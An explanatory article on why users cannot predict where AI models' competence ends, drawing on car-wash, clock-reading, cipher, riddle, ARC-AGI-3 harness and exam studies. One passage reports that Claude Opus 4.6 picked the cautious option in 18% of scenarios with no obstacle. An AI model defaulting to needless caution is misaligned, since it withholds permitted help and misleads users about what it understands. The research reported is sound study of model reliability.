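# Why users cannot tell where an AI model's competence ends, and what that means for trust

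## What does it mean that a model's limits are hidden from its users?

General-purpose AI models are large language models, or systems built on them, that accept open-ended requests. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are the best-known products of this kind. These models do some hard tasks well and fail at some easy ones, which researchers call jaggedness. Capability opacity is the separate problem that users usually cannot tell in advance which tasks a model will get wrong, and often cannot tell from the answer either. This matters because users have to decide whether to rely on each answer.

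In the summer of 2025, AI systems from Google and OpenAI solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best high-school students. A few months later, Anuradha Weeraman, a software engineer in Sri Lanka, gave several chatbots a much easier problem. He told them he needed to take his car to a repair shop 50 metres away and asked whether he should walk or drive. The Indian Express reported that they recommended walking, even though he needed to bring the car. In February 2026, a version with a car wash instead of a repair shop spread across social media. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that all four assistants in the original post made the same mistake.

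The other well-known case is reading clocks. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly AI survey from the university's Institute for Human-Centered AI, contrasts the Olympiad result with ClockBench, a test that the technologist Alek Safar built from 180 analog clock designs. The best model in March 2026, GPT-5.4 High, read 50.6% of the clocks correctly (the survey's list of highlights has 50.1%), against about 90% for people. People who misread a clock were typically off by three minutes, while the models' median errors ranged from about one to three hours.

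Both contrasts are a little weaker because they mix different systems. Gemini Deep Think won the Olympiad medal, GPT-5.4 High topped the clock chart, and Weeraman was asking ordinary chatbots. Claude Opus 4.6 shows the contrast within a single model. In March 2026 it led the Arena leaderboard, which ranks models by people's votes between competing answers. Wunderlich (2026), in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, asked each model the car-wash question ten times for Opper, a company that sells access to models. Opus 4.6 answered "drive" every time, but it scored only about 9% on the AI Index's clock chart.

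Newer models are much better at reading clocks. The best ClockBench score was 13.3% when the test appeared in September 2025. A year later, GPT-5.6 Sol Max led with 66.7%, as Illingworth (2026) reports in *AI Has No Idea What Your Week Costs*. The test is harder than reading an ordinary clock, since 37 of its 180 clocks show impossible times, according to The Decoder's *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock*. On simpler dials, current models may be close to reliable. Cazzaniga (2026), in *It's Always 10:10*, used two AI readers to check the clocks in 1,799 computer-generated images, and they agreed on at least 96% of the dials. This doesn't show that the readings were accurate, because both readers could have made the same errors.

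The car-wash question is harder to track over time because it may well be in the training data of any model trained after February 2026. A right answer to that exact wording now proves little. Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, assembled 1,145 questions with a similar trap, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon or fuelling a battery-electric car at a petrol station. Claude Opus 4.7 identified the impossibility and declined to plan around it in 54.8% of cases, and GPT-5.5 did so in 45.5%. Wu and colleagues selected questions that had fooled a strong model during construction, so their figures show that the weakness persisted in mid-2026 but not how often an ordinary user would run into it.

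### What a language model does

A language model is a program that continues text. Developers train it on an enormous collection of documents, adjusting billions of internal numbers until it predicts the next fragment of text well. To answer a question, the model picks a likely fragment, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. Models that accept pictures convert them into numbers and process those along with the words. Developers also use reinforcement learning, in which the model works through thousands of maths problems, for example, and the training strengthens whatever led to right answers.

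A model usually picks each word partly by chance. This is why GPT-5 could answer the car-wash question correctly in seven of Wunderlich's ten runs and wrongly in the other three, with nothing changed between runs.

A likely answer is often correct, but not always. *Do Vision-Language Models Measure Up?* (2025) found that GPT-5 answered "10:10" for more than a fifth of the photographs of real clocks, although few clocks in the test showed that time. Sellers set watches to 10:10 in advertisements because buyers find it attractive, according to Popular Science's *Why does AI suck at making clocks?* Presumably, 10:10 is a good guess for clock pictures in general, and the model sometimes gave that guess instead of reading the clock.

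### The basic terms

Jaggedness is uneven performance across tasks that people judge to be similar in kind or difficulty. Opus 4.6, for example, performed unevenly on the car-wash and clock tasks, though most people would call both easy. The capability boundary separates the tasks a given model does reliably from those it does not. In Wunderlich's test, the car-wash question was inside the boundary for Gemini 3 Pro, which was right ten times out of ten, and outside it for GPT-5.2, which was never right. Local reliability is the probability that a model is right on a particular task, as opposed to its average score. GPT-5's local reliability on the car-wash question was roughly 70%, though ten runs give only a loose estimate. Nobody could have worked out that figure from the model's exam results.

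A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact, such as an invented court case with a plausible name and date. The advice to walk to the car wash fails differently. Its facts are correct, since 50 metres is a short distance and walking saves fuel, but the car has to be there to be washed. A user who checked every fact in the answer would find no errors and could still follow the bad advice.

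Model calibration is the match between a model's stated or measured confidence and how often it is right. If a well-calibrated model gives a hundred answers with 90% confidence in each, about ninety should be correct. User calibration is the match between a user's confidence in the model's answers and how often those answers are right. Someone who felt 90% sure of GPT-5.4's readings on ClockBench would be badly calibrated, since about half were wrong. Users can be badly calibrated even when the model is well calibrated, because they may never see the model's confidence or may ignore it.

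### Mistakes, uneven mistakes and hidden limits

Capability opacity is users' inability to see how a model's mistakes are distributed across tasks. People tend to confuse it with two other facts, that models make mistakes and that they make more of them on some tasks than others. Both can be true even when users can see the pattern.

If a thermometer gives a wrong reading one time in fifty, at random, an owner who knows that rate knows the risk of each reading and can plan for it, for instance by measuring twice.

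A chat window accepts any request that a person can put into words, so it gives users no clue to where the model's abilities end. A pocket calculator's abilities are more lopsided than those of any language model, since it multiplies faster than any person and cannot write a sentence, but this causes no trouble because the keys show what the device is for. Users cannot type in most of the requests it can't handle, and dividing by zero brings up an error message. The Indian Express points out that calculators outpaced people at sums as far back as the 1960s but could not replace accountants. Everyone could see which parts of an accountant's work a calculator could not do.

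People don't get a list of a human expert's limits, but they can rely on human skills being related closely enough for one to be evidence of another. Someone who solves Olympiad problems can almost certainly read a clock. Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, wrote in 2024 that people's knowledge and problem-solving abilities are "all highly correlated" and improve together from birth to adulthood.

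The correlation is weaker than that suggests. When Wunderlich arranged for 10,000 people to answer the car-wash question, with two buttons and no further context, 28.5% of them chose walking. Experts have blind spots too. Still, a person who can do the hard thing can probably do the easy thing, while the clock scores show how badly the same inference can fail for a model.

Users can to some extent learn where a model's competence ends, as they learn a colleague's weak spots, but what they learn applies to one model in one setting. In *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026), researchers gave four models the same eye charts and asked which way each symbol pointed. In the fast mode, GPT scored 97.0%, Grok 64.1% and Gemini 43.0%. In the slower "thinking" mode, Grok rose to 96.6% and GPT slipped to 93.3%.

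Users also can't rely on a newer or better-known model to be more competent. GPT-5 passed the car-wash question in most of Wunderlich's runs, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 failed it every time, while the lightweight Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite was always right. On clean clock images in *State Beyond Appearance* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro came within a minute of the right time in 22.0% of cases, compared with 67.2% for a small model tuned to read dials.

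Whether a model answers a question correctly can depend on the text around it. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the bare car-wash question twenty times and got no correct answer. With instructions to set out the situation and the task before answering, the model was right 85% of the time. In a follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), the same kind of instructions brought Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 100% on their own, but to only 30% or 0% inside the longer prompts typical of finished products. These are small studies of a single question. But the companies that build such products write those longer prompts, and users generally don't see them, so they don't see part of what determines where the model's competence ends.

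Users may not be able to tell from an answer that it is wrong. IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think* quotes a model's argument that walking to the car wash would be quicker than starting the car, pulling out and finding a spot. That reasoning is sensible for most short trips, and a reader who had not already noticed that the car has to be at the car wash would find nothing odd in it. The example became a joke because this mistake is easy to see. A user with a question about taxes or a drug interaction may be asking precisely because they could not spot the error.

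Correct answers can also mislead users about what a model understands. One of Wunderlich's models, Sonar Pro, sometimes correctly recommended driving, but its reason was that walking burns calories and producing food takes energy. Li and colleagues tested systematically for right answers reached without understanding. They wrote 100 scenarios with an unstated obstacle and paired each with a near-identical copy in which a small edit, such as replacing a couch with a lamp, removed the obstacle. A model that understands the obstacle should change its answer. Claude Opus 4.6 was right on essentially every trial where the obstacle applied, but it also chose the more cautious option in 18% of trials without one, compared with 10% for human raters. Some of its right answers therefore seem to come from a habit of caution, and a user who saw only those answers would overestimate its understanding.

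Asking a model about a fact does not show whether it will apply that fact in a task. Wu and colleagues took cases in which models had detected a trap but gone along with the request anyway, and asked about the underlying common sense without the misleading task. The models could often answer correctly. So a model might correctly answer that a slotted spoon won't hold water and still give the user a detailed plan for carrying water in one.

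### Where the terms come from

Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues introduced the term "jagged technological frontier" in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, a 2023 working paper on an experiment with management consultants, later published in *Organization Science*. VentureBeat's *Frontier models are failing one in three production attempts* (2026) credits the shorter "jagged frontier" to co-author Ethan Mollick. The frontier separates tasks on which AI assistance improves a person's work from tasks on which it makes the work worse, and tasks that look equally difficult can fall on either side. It therefore describes a person and a model working together, whereas the capability boundary concerns the model alone. A task could be beyond the model's own ability without making the work worse, if the person caught the model's errors.

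Karpathy's term "jagged intelligence", from a 2024 social media post, describes the model by itself. He wrote that some things work extremely well by human standards while others fail catastrophically, "and it's not always obvious which is which." That last clause is about opacity. The working paper raised the same concern, arguing that workers find it hard to know beforehand where the frontier lies. Later definitions often keep the unevenness but leave out the opacity. For example, MIT Sloan's *What is the jagged AI frontier?* defines the term by AI's nonintuitive strengths and weaknesses relative to people and how these change over time. A published table of scores can show unevenness to anyone who looks it up, but most of what people ask a model has never been in a benchmark.

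## Why is a model's performance so uneven?

Companies rarely publish everything they trained a model on, so outsiders usually can't trace a particular failure to its cause. Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities*, avoided this problem by training a small language model from scratch on a single puzzle. Because he knew all of its training data, he could find where its competence ended and explain why.

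### Watching a boundary form

The 15 puzzle is a four-by-four grid with fifteen numbered tiles and one gap. The player slides tiles into the gap until they are in order from 1 to 15. Bhatia invented a language for the puzzle with 17 symbols: one for each tile, one for the gap, and a full stop to mark a solved puzzle. Each sentence gives the starting board in 16 symbols, then the tiles to slide, in order, and then the full stop. He generated a million random boards and had an ordinary algorithm solve each one. He then trained a GPT, the type of neural network behind ChatGPT, to predict the next symbol in the resulting sentences.

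Before training, the network made random moves, most of them physically impossible. After training, it solved 99.9% of random boards. On 2,996 of 3,000 test boards, it made exactly the moves the algorithm would have made. It can't have relied on memorised boards, because the puzzle has more than ten trillion arrangements and the test boards were new to it.

Bhatia then gave the model a board that was one move from the solution. It made a few moves and then tried to slide a tile that could not move. It failed in the same way on a board that was already solved, where it only had to produce the full stop. The model assigned its first wrong moves a probability of over 97%, so its confidence did not indicate the errors either.

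The gap in the model's ability comes from training on randomly shuffled boards, which are almost always well scrambled. Most take at least 30 moves to solve. Only about one in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so a million random boards probably include none. Bhatia plotted accuracy against difficulty and found that the model was near-perfect on the kind of board that filled its training data but far less accurate on easier ones.

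Every solution passes through a board that is one move from the end, so the training sentences included such a board a million times, but always after a long list of moves and almost certainly never at the start. The model can therefore finish a puzzle when its own moves have led to the last step, but it fails when the puzzle begins there, whereas a person who knew the last step could do it in either case.

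Bhatia's experiment shows that learning from examples alone can produce a jagged boundary. It is harder to say whether this explains a given failure in ChatGPT, because commercial models learn from far more varied text, including plenty of easy problems, and then go through further training. The car-wash question may be a similar case, because people have little reason to write down that a car must be present to be washed. That is a guess, and checking it would require access to the training data.

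### Models favour likely text

Large models also do better on what is common in their training data, and the evidence for this is firmer. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) reasoned that a system trained to predict text should show traces of that training whatever people use it for. (Autoregression here means predicting each word from the words before it.) They expected models to do worse on rare tasks than on common ones of equal complexity, and to do worse when the right answer was an unlikely piece of text, even if the task had only one right answer.

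Their main example was the shift cipher, which encodes a message by moving every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. Internet forums use a shift of 13 to hide spoilers and puzzle hints, and it is about 60 times more common in online text than a shift of 2. The decoding procedure is the same for both. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, if they don't come, so be it" when it was encoded with a shift of 13. When the same sentence was encoded with a shift of 2, GPT-4 produced "Well, if there isn't cake, to be it."

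To test the effect of the answer itself, McCoy and colleagues kept the shift at 13 and varied the hidden sentence. They took likely sentences from a news service, then swapped in improbable words to make sentences such as "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" They shuffled the words of those sentences to make a third, even less likely set. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the most likely sentences and 13% of the least likely. Some of its errors were fluent English. For example, when the answer was "Sorry, Annathon writes to our Copyright Users", GPT-4 changed "Annathon" to "Annabeth" and "Copyright" to "Prophetic".

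Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, shows why this might happen. The model has to find the output that is most probable given the input, and this probability splits into two factors:

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

The first factor on the right measures how well a candidate answer fits the coded message. The second measures how likely that answer is as text on its own. Only one sentence fits the coded message, so the first factor should be zero for all the others and the second should make no difference. But a trained model only estimates the fit, and its estimate leaves several candidates possible, which gives the more ordinary sentence an advantage. McCoy and colleagues use the formula to describe the problem that training has shaped a model to solve. They don't claim that the model actually computes the two factors.

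The pattern also appeared in tasks other than ciphers. GPT-4 reversed a list of words correctly 97% of the time when the result was a likely sentence and 53% of the time when it was an unlikely one. In one example, it correctly multiplied 328 by 9/5 and added 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. When asked to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31, it answered 457.6 instead of 490.2. The journal version of *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy et al., 2024) extended the work to Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0 and again found that probability affected accuracy.

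Those models have since given way to reasoning models, which write out a long series of intermediate steps before they answer. Developers use reinforcement learning to make those steps more effective. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested an early reasoning model, OpenAI's o1-preview. It did much better than earlier models on rare tasks. For example, it formed acronyms from the second letters of words with 99.9% accuracy, against 100% for the usual first letters. On ciphers, however, its accuracy still ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely.

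Near-perfect scores on both common and rare versions of a task can also hide a difference in how a model handles them. When McCoy and colleagues made the sorting task harder by using only words that began with "i", o1 was substantially better at alphabetical order than at reverse alphabetical order. It also got nearly all of the common and rare acronyms right, but produced far more intermediate text for the rare ones.

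This cause is well established for the models tested. McCoy and colleagues derived their predictions from the training method and then confirmed them on many tasks and several companies' models. The size of the effect in the models of late 2026 is less certain. A model that can run a short program to decode a cipher avoids the problem, and the researchers suggest code execution as a possible remedy. But the bias seems to have outlasted the early models, since GPT-5's tendency to read clocks as 10:10 looks much like it.

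### Stock answers to altered questions

A famous puzzle followed by its usual answer is a special case of likely text. The two appear together so often in the model's training data that the opening of the puzzle may be enough to make the model give that answer, even when someone has changed the puzzle.

*PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) presents 25 classic logic puzzles and 149 new variants that look similar but have different answers. In one classic riddle, a man calls a dog, which crosses a river without using the bridge or getting wet. The stock solution is that the river is frozen. One variant is set on a hot, rainy day, which rules out ice, and the man ends up soaked. In a multiple-choice version, Mukhopadhyay and colleagues asked whether it was more likely that the river was frozen or the dog was bald.

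They tested eleven models, and the strongest came close to perfect accuracy on the original puzzles. Three people marked six commercial models' answers to the variants:

| Model | Correct on the 149 altered puzzles |
| --- | --- |
| o3 | 59.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 54.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 48.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 46.3% |
| GPT-4o | 29.5% |

An automatic checker marked the answers of the five smaller open models, which scored between 22.1% and 49.7%. Many wrong answers repeated the stock solution along with reasoning that no longer applied, which Mukhopadhyay and colleagues call phantom recall.

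A lower score alone doesn't prove that memory is to blame, because the altered puzzles are also stranger than the originals. A later experiment, *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026), measured memory directly. It paired 30 well-known riddles with copies that had the trick removed. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse's name. In the altered copy, he leaves on Monday, simply because Monday is three days after Friday.

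Nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 84.9% on the real riddles and 50.7% on the altered ones. The 100 human participants scored 50.5% on the real riddles and 80.5% on the altered ones. Looking for a trick that wasn't there accounted for 90.8% of the models' mistakes on altered riddles.

Fascendini and colleagues then gave each model the first 40% of each original riddle and asked it to continue word for word. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to solve that riddle and the less likely to solve the altered copy. Difficulty doesn't easily explain this, since an easy subject or clear wording ought to help with both versions. It's still a correlation, but I would be surprised if memory played no part. The effect itself appeared in all nine models.

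Reasoning before answering reduces the problem. Fascendini and colleagues ran all nine models without their extended reasoning modes, so their figures may overstate how often users of those modes would see the failure. On the PHANTOM RECALL variants, the reasoning model o3 solved 48 puzzles that GPT-4o missed, while GPT-4o solved only three that o3 missed. But o3 still got about 40% of the variants wrong. A user who tests a model on a famous riddle therefore learns very little about how it will handle a changed one.

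### Tokens and letters

Before a language model receives text, software cuts it into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a number. A common word often becomes a single number, which doesn't show how the word is spelled. People often blame this for the "strawberry" problem, in which chatbots miscounted the letters in that word.

Tokens hide letters less than this explanation suggests. McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to spell 1,000 words that were each a single token, and the models spelled 99.8% and 99.9% of them correctly. They had evidently learned the spellings during training and could recall them much as they might recall a word's meaning.

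Some counting errors also look more like the bias towards likely text than an effect of tokens. In one example, GPT-4 correctly counted 30 letters but also answered 30 when there were 29. The number 30 is much more common in writing than 29, and tokens don't obviously explain why one count should be easier than the other.

Models work on tokens, which makes tasks with letters more roundabout. It is unsettled how much of their trouble with letters comes from this. The spelling test rules out the simple version of this explanation, in which the model has no access to the letters at all.

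### Practice on tasks that a computer can check

One proposed cause lies in the later stages of training. Andrej Karpathy (2025) argues in *Verifiability* that models improve fastest on tasks they can practise by reinforcement learning. For this to work, a model must be able to start afresh after each attempt, make very many attempts, and have each result scored automatically. Maths problems and computer code meet these conditions much better than creative work, strategic work, or tasks that mix common sense with knowledge of a particular situation. Karpathy expects models to advance quickly in maths and code, perhaps beyond the best human experts. Progress on the other tasks has to depend on imitation or on skills carrying over from other training.

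The Olympiad results fit this account, and so do o1's gains on ciphers and acronyms, where a computer can check the answers. But neither case shows how much reinforcement learning contributed. o1 also writes out its working before it answers, and earlier models did better when users asked them to do that.

Clock reading fits Karpathy's theory less well. A program can draw any number of clocks and record the correct time for each, so the task meets all of his conditions. Yet even the best models remain well behind people on ClockBench. The car-wash question is also awkward for the theory. *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, an account of a talk he gave in 2026, presents it as a typical failure outside the verifiable domains, but the right answer is a single word, "drive", which a computer can check as easily as a sum.

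So even when a task is checkable, someone still has to build the exercises and include them in training. Karpathy seems to accept this. According to *Jagged Intelligence*, a set of notes on his views, he also blames companies' choices about training data. For example, he attributes much of GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5 at chess to someone at OpenAI adding a large amount of chess data. This anecdote is second-hand, but the same explanation would account for the clocks.

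It also makes the theory harder to refute, because anyone can explain a weakness by supposing that the company never trained for it. Researchers also have no easy way to score uncheckable skills, which makes it hard to show that they lag behind. A better test would be to train copies of one model with and without reinforcement learning, then compare their progress on checkable and uncheckable tasks, using human judges where necessary. Karpathy's essay offers no such experiment, so his argument, though plausible, is conjecture for now.

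### The wording and the software around the model

ARC-AGI-3 is another apparent counterexample that turned out to have a different explanation. It is a set of simple two-dimensional games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal by experimenting. A computer can score every attempt, yet in July 2026 GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and the older GPT-5.5 scored 0.4%. OpenAI was puzzled by the low scores because it credited GPT-5.6 Sol with solving a longstanding open problem in mathematics.

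OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces much of the model's low score to the harness, the software that passes each game to the model and carries its moves back. After every move, the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also began deleting the oldest part. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

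OpenAI had an obvious interest in blaming the test. However, the organisation that runs it found a large effect too when it tested GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two harnesses, published on the same day. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness preserves its hidden reasoning and condenses long histories. Astra's best scores were 62.7% and 99.9%. ARC Prize also varied the reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before acting:

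| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Going by the first column, Astra seems to need a lot of reasoning to play these games, but the second column suggests that it needs hardly any if the software preserves what it has already worked out. Results are uneven even within the first column, where Astra scored worse with a little reasoning than with none.

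ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare companies' models under the same minimal conditions, and the Provider Adapter to find out what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. Neither column is the true score, and comparing a score from one with a score from the other is misleading. *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, an article on the technology news site TNW, describes how reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the figures came from different harnesses. TNW had made the same comparison in its own launch coverage.

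Wording has smaller but similar effects. When Mukhopadhyay and colleagues added explicit prohibitions to their prompts, such as telling the model not to make assumptions about missing information, the five open models improved by 4.7 to 10.1 percentage points on the altered puzzles. A prompt that helps one model can harm another. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) generated instructions that spelled out a strategy for decoding shift ciphers. With a shift of 10, these instructions improved Llama 3.1 405B's accuracy but reduced GPT-4o's.

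This cause has the most direct evidence, because the experimenters kept the model the same and changed only the set-up around it. The limits of a model's competence therefore depend partly on that set-up. A company can shift them by changing how its product stores a conversation, and users may never learn that anything has changed.

### Several explanations for one failure

Even when these causes are known, a single mistake is hard to diagnose. The car-wash failure could come from a bias towards likely text, since walking is the usual advice for a distance of 50 metres. It could also be a stock answer to a familiar kind of question about short trips. Karpathy would point to a lack of practice on problems of this type. For this question, experimenters have directly manipulated only the prompt. Jo showed that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could reach the right answer with added instructions, but not why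 it got the bare question wrong.

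## Do models fail where people would expect them to?

Users wouldn't need to know why a model fails if they could predict when it would. The obvious predictor is how hard a task is for people. Difficulty concordance is the degree to which a model fails more often on tasks that people find harder. If concordance were perfect, a model would fail only on tasks above some level of human difficulty. Users could then give the model any task below that level, and either check its work on harder tasks or do those themselves.

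A model can fail more often on harder tasks without being safe on easy ones. Suppose it gets 5% of easy tasks wrong, 30% of middling ones and 80% of hard ones. Its failures closely track how hard people find the tasks, but someone who gives it only easy tasks will still get one wrong answer in twenty. To delegate without checking, that person needs the model to have what researchers call a safe zone, a level of difficulty below which its error rate is close to zero. Most studies report a correlation between human difficulty and model errors, which can be high even when there is no safe zone.

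### The 2024 study in *Nature*

In *Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable* (*Nature*, 2024), Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues looked for a safe zone. They tested OpenAI's GPT models, Meta's LLaMA models and BLOOM, a family of models built in the open by a community of scientists. The tasks were addition, anagrams, questions about places, science questions, and transformations such as putting a date into another format. The researchers classed each response as correct, incorrect or avoidant, meaning that the model did not commit to an answer.

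The models were less accurate on tasks that people consider difficult, as people would expect, but they also made mistakes on simple tasks. In Universitat Politècnica de València's *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable*, a press release on the study, co-author Yael Moros Daval concludes that there is no "safe zone" in which users can trust the models to work perfectly. Newer models had improved mostly on the difficult tasks, not the easy ones. This made them better overall but widened the gap between where they failed and where people would expect them to.

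Newer models were also much more likely to give a wrong answer instead of avoiding the question. The models did not hold back more as questions got harder, which people tend to do.

Zhou and colleagues then tested whether people could catch the errors. Participants could recognise which tasks were hard, but they often accepted wrong answers to those tasks as correct, even though they could choose "I'm not sure". This weakens the case for trusting the model on easy tasks and checking it on hard ones, because the models still made some errors on easy tasks and people often missed errors on hard ones.

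These results describe models from before 2025. Zhou and colleagues later published examples from four models that were too new for the paper but are now old, including OpenAI's o1-preview. o1-preview unscrambled "tnelcccerneiumleoes" into "electroluminescence" but turned "myyum" into "mummy" instead of "yummy". They picked such pairs to show that the problem still existed. One pair is enough to show that, but hand-picked examples can't show how common the problem was.

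### Exam questions with known error rates

*KCSAT-ML* (Park, Kim and Kim, 2026) tested more recent models on the mathematics section of South Korea's college entrance exam. Roughly half a million people take the exam each year, and an educational broadcaster publishes the percentage who got each of the harder questions wrong. Park and colleagues matched those error rates to 339 questions from 2014 to 2025. They removed the answer options from multiple-choice questions so that models couldn't score by guessing.

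The models' combined accuracy fell as human difficulty rose, both with minimal reasoning and with extended reasoning:

| Examinees who got the question wrong | Questions | Model accuracy, minimal reasoning | Model accuracy, extended reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Up to 50% | 148 | 45.7% | 83.0% |
| 51–75% | 113 | 32.5% | 69.7% |
| 76–100% | 78 | 25.3% | 58.6% |

Even with extended reasoning, the models got 17% of the easiest group wrong. But that group includes questions that half the examinees missed, and it leaves out the exam's simplest questions because nobody publishes error rates for them. So although the table shows that models did worse on the questions people found harder, we can't tell from it whether models are reliable on the simplest ones.

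Human error rates were only a moderate guide to which questions the models would miss. They accounted for 27% of the variation in average accuracy between questions when the models used minimal reasoning, and 18% when they used extended reasoning. The exam's designers had also marked difficulty by making each question worth three or four points, and these ratings accounted for 15% and 5%. The comparison is a little unfair to the designers, since a choice between two values can't carry much information. But a user deciding whether to delegate a task has only a rough impression of its difficulty, which is closer to the designers' ratings than to results from half a million people.

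Reasoning had opposite effects on weak and strong models. Park and colleagues fitted a line for each model relating its error rate on a question to the examinees' error rate. A slope of 1 means that the model's error rate rose by one percentage point for each point the examinees' rose. With reasoning, the slope for the small Qwen3-VL-2B rose from 0.44 to 0.88, so its failures became more like the examinees'. The slope fell from 0.74 to 0.14 for GPT-5.1 and from 0.81 to 0.32 for Claude Opus 4.5.

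The exact slopes may be unreliable. If the published intercepts are ordinary regression intercepts, GPT-5.1's line implies an average error rate below 1%, but its reported accuracy with high reasoning is 93.2%, an error rate of 6.8%. A flat line also partly reflects how few errors a model made. Gemini 3 Pro scored 99.4%, so it missed about two of 339 questions, too few to show much of a pattern.

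Park and colleagues go further and claim that models with nearly the same score can fail in opposite places. One might miss what people find hard, while another solves the hardest questions and slips on easy ones. Their evidence is a measure they call difficulty-aligned reasoning gain:

DRG = (H_off − H_on) − (E_off − E_on)

The score compares how much reasoning helps a model on hard questions with how much it helps on easy ones. Reasoning helps when it lowers the share of questions on which the model does worse than the examinees. A positive score means that it helped more on the hard questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored +24.3 percentage points and Claude Sonnet 4 scored −4.0, although their accuracy was comparable.

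DRG measures where reasoning helped, though, while users care about which errors remain. A model that was already good at the easy questions could get a high value because only hard ones were left to fix. Models with equal scores can fail in opposite patterns, and this may well be common, but DRG doesn't show it directly.

Some of the test's individual questions better show that a model can perform well and still fail in odd ways. On one question from the 2019 exam, which 37.7% of examinees missed, the open model GPT-OSS-120B gave the right answer, 4, with minimal reasoning. With more reasoning, it wrote a derivation several times as long and in all five attempts arrived at 16 or 4√13. Such reversals were uncommon, affecting between 2.0% and 5.4% of the 204 questions that fewer than 60% of examinees missed, depending on the model. Reasoning greatly improved performance overall, but it also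 introduced a few errors on questions that the models could already answer.

### What happens when a model reasons for longer

*LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) examines how reasoning affects a single model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, which has low, medium and high reasoning settings. It uses about 4,000 problems from the AMC, a mathematics competition for secondary-school students, each with a difficulty score estimated from students' results.

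They compared this score with the model's own difficulty, which they predicted from the network's internal activity before it began to answer. A rank correlation is 1 when two measures put the problems in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The correlation between human difficulty and the model's predicted difficulty fell from about 0.65 at the low setting to about 0.45 at the high one. So as the model got better at solving the problems, their difficulty for the model matched their difficulty for students less closely.

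Part of that drop may come from noisier predictions. Their correlation with the model's real success rate also fell, from 0.58 to 0.40, and a noisier measure usually correlates less with anything else. But noise can't be the full explanation, because at every reasoning setting the predictions still identified the problems the model would get wrong better than the students' results did. If a problem's difficulty for the model were just its difficulty for humans, measured badly, the students' results should have been the better predictor.

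The model did write longer reasoning on problems that students found hard, even when it could solve them reliably. Park and colleagues saw the same pattern on the Korean exam, where models produced roughly 100 more tokens for each additional percentage point of examinees who missed a question. A user who waits a long time for an answer can reasonably guess that people would find the question hard, but has much less reason to think the model will get it wrong.

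### Words that people find and models miss

Mathematics problems get harder in ways that often affect both people and models, such as needing more steps. Word puzzles show more clearly the difficulties that only people or only models have. In the *New York Times* Spelling Bee, players make as many words as they can from seven letters. Each word must have at least four letters and include one required letter. Tuck and Verma (2025), in *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models*, gave 58 of these puzzles to Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5-mini and five Qwen3 models, in 39 set-ups with different amounts of reasoning. They knew how many of 10,000 human solvers had found each word.

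The models tended to miss the words that people missed, with correlations between 0.28 and 0.42, but they also missed some words that most people found. Between 83% and 91% of solvers found "data", "loll" and "acai", while 94% to 98% of the model set-ups missed them. Thirty of the 39 set-ups were Qwen3 models, which did poorly on the puzzles in general, but even if all 30 missed these words, most of the nine Claude and GPT set-ups must have missed them too.

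Tuck and Verma attribute these failures to the bias towards likely text, which leads models to pass over words whose spelling looks unusual, even when the words fit the rules. This is plausible for "acai" but less obvious for "data", which isn't a rare word. They suggest that even a common word can become unlikely once the letters are restricted.

Word length also affected the models far more than it affected people. The human success rate was about 1.3 times lower for long words than for short ones, while the rate for small models was up to 71 times lower. A person choosing which puzzles to give a model would have little reason to think about length, because it makes so little difference to people.

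The human figures probably overstate the solvers' ability a little, since the game offers optional hints about the remaining words. Finding every word in a puzzle is also an unusual task to give a model. But the example shows that a moderate correlation can coexist with failures that people would not predict from their own experience of the task.

### Where models do struggle like people

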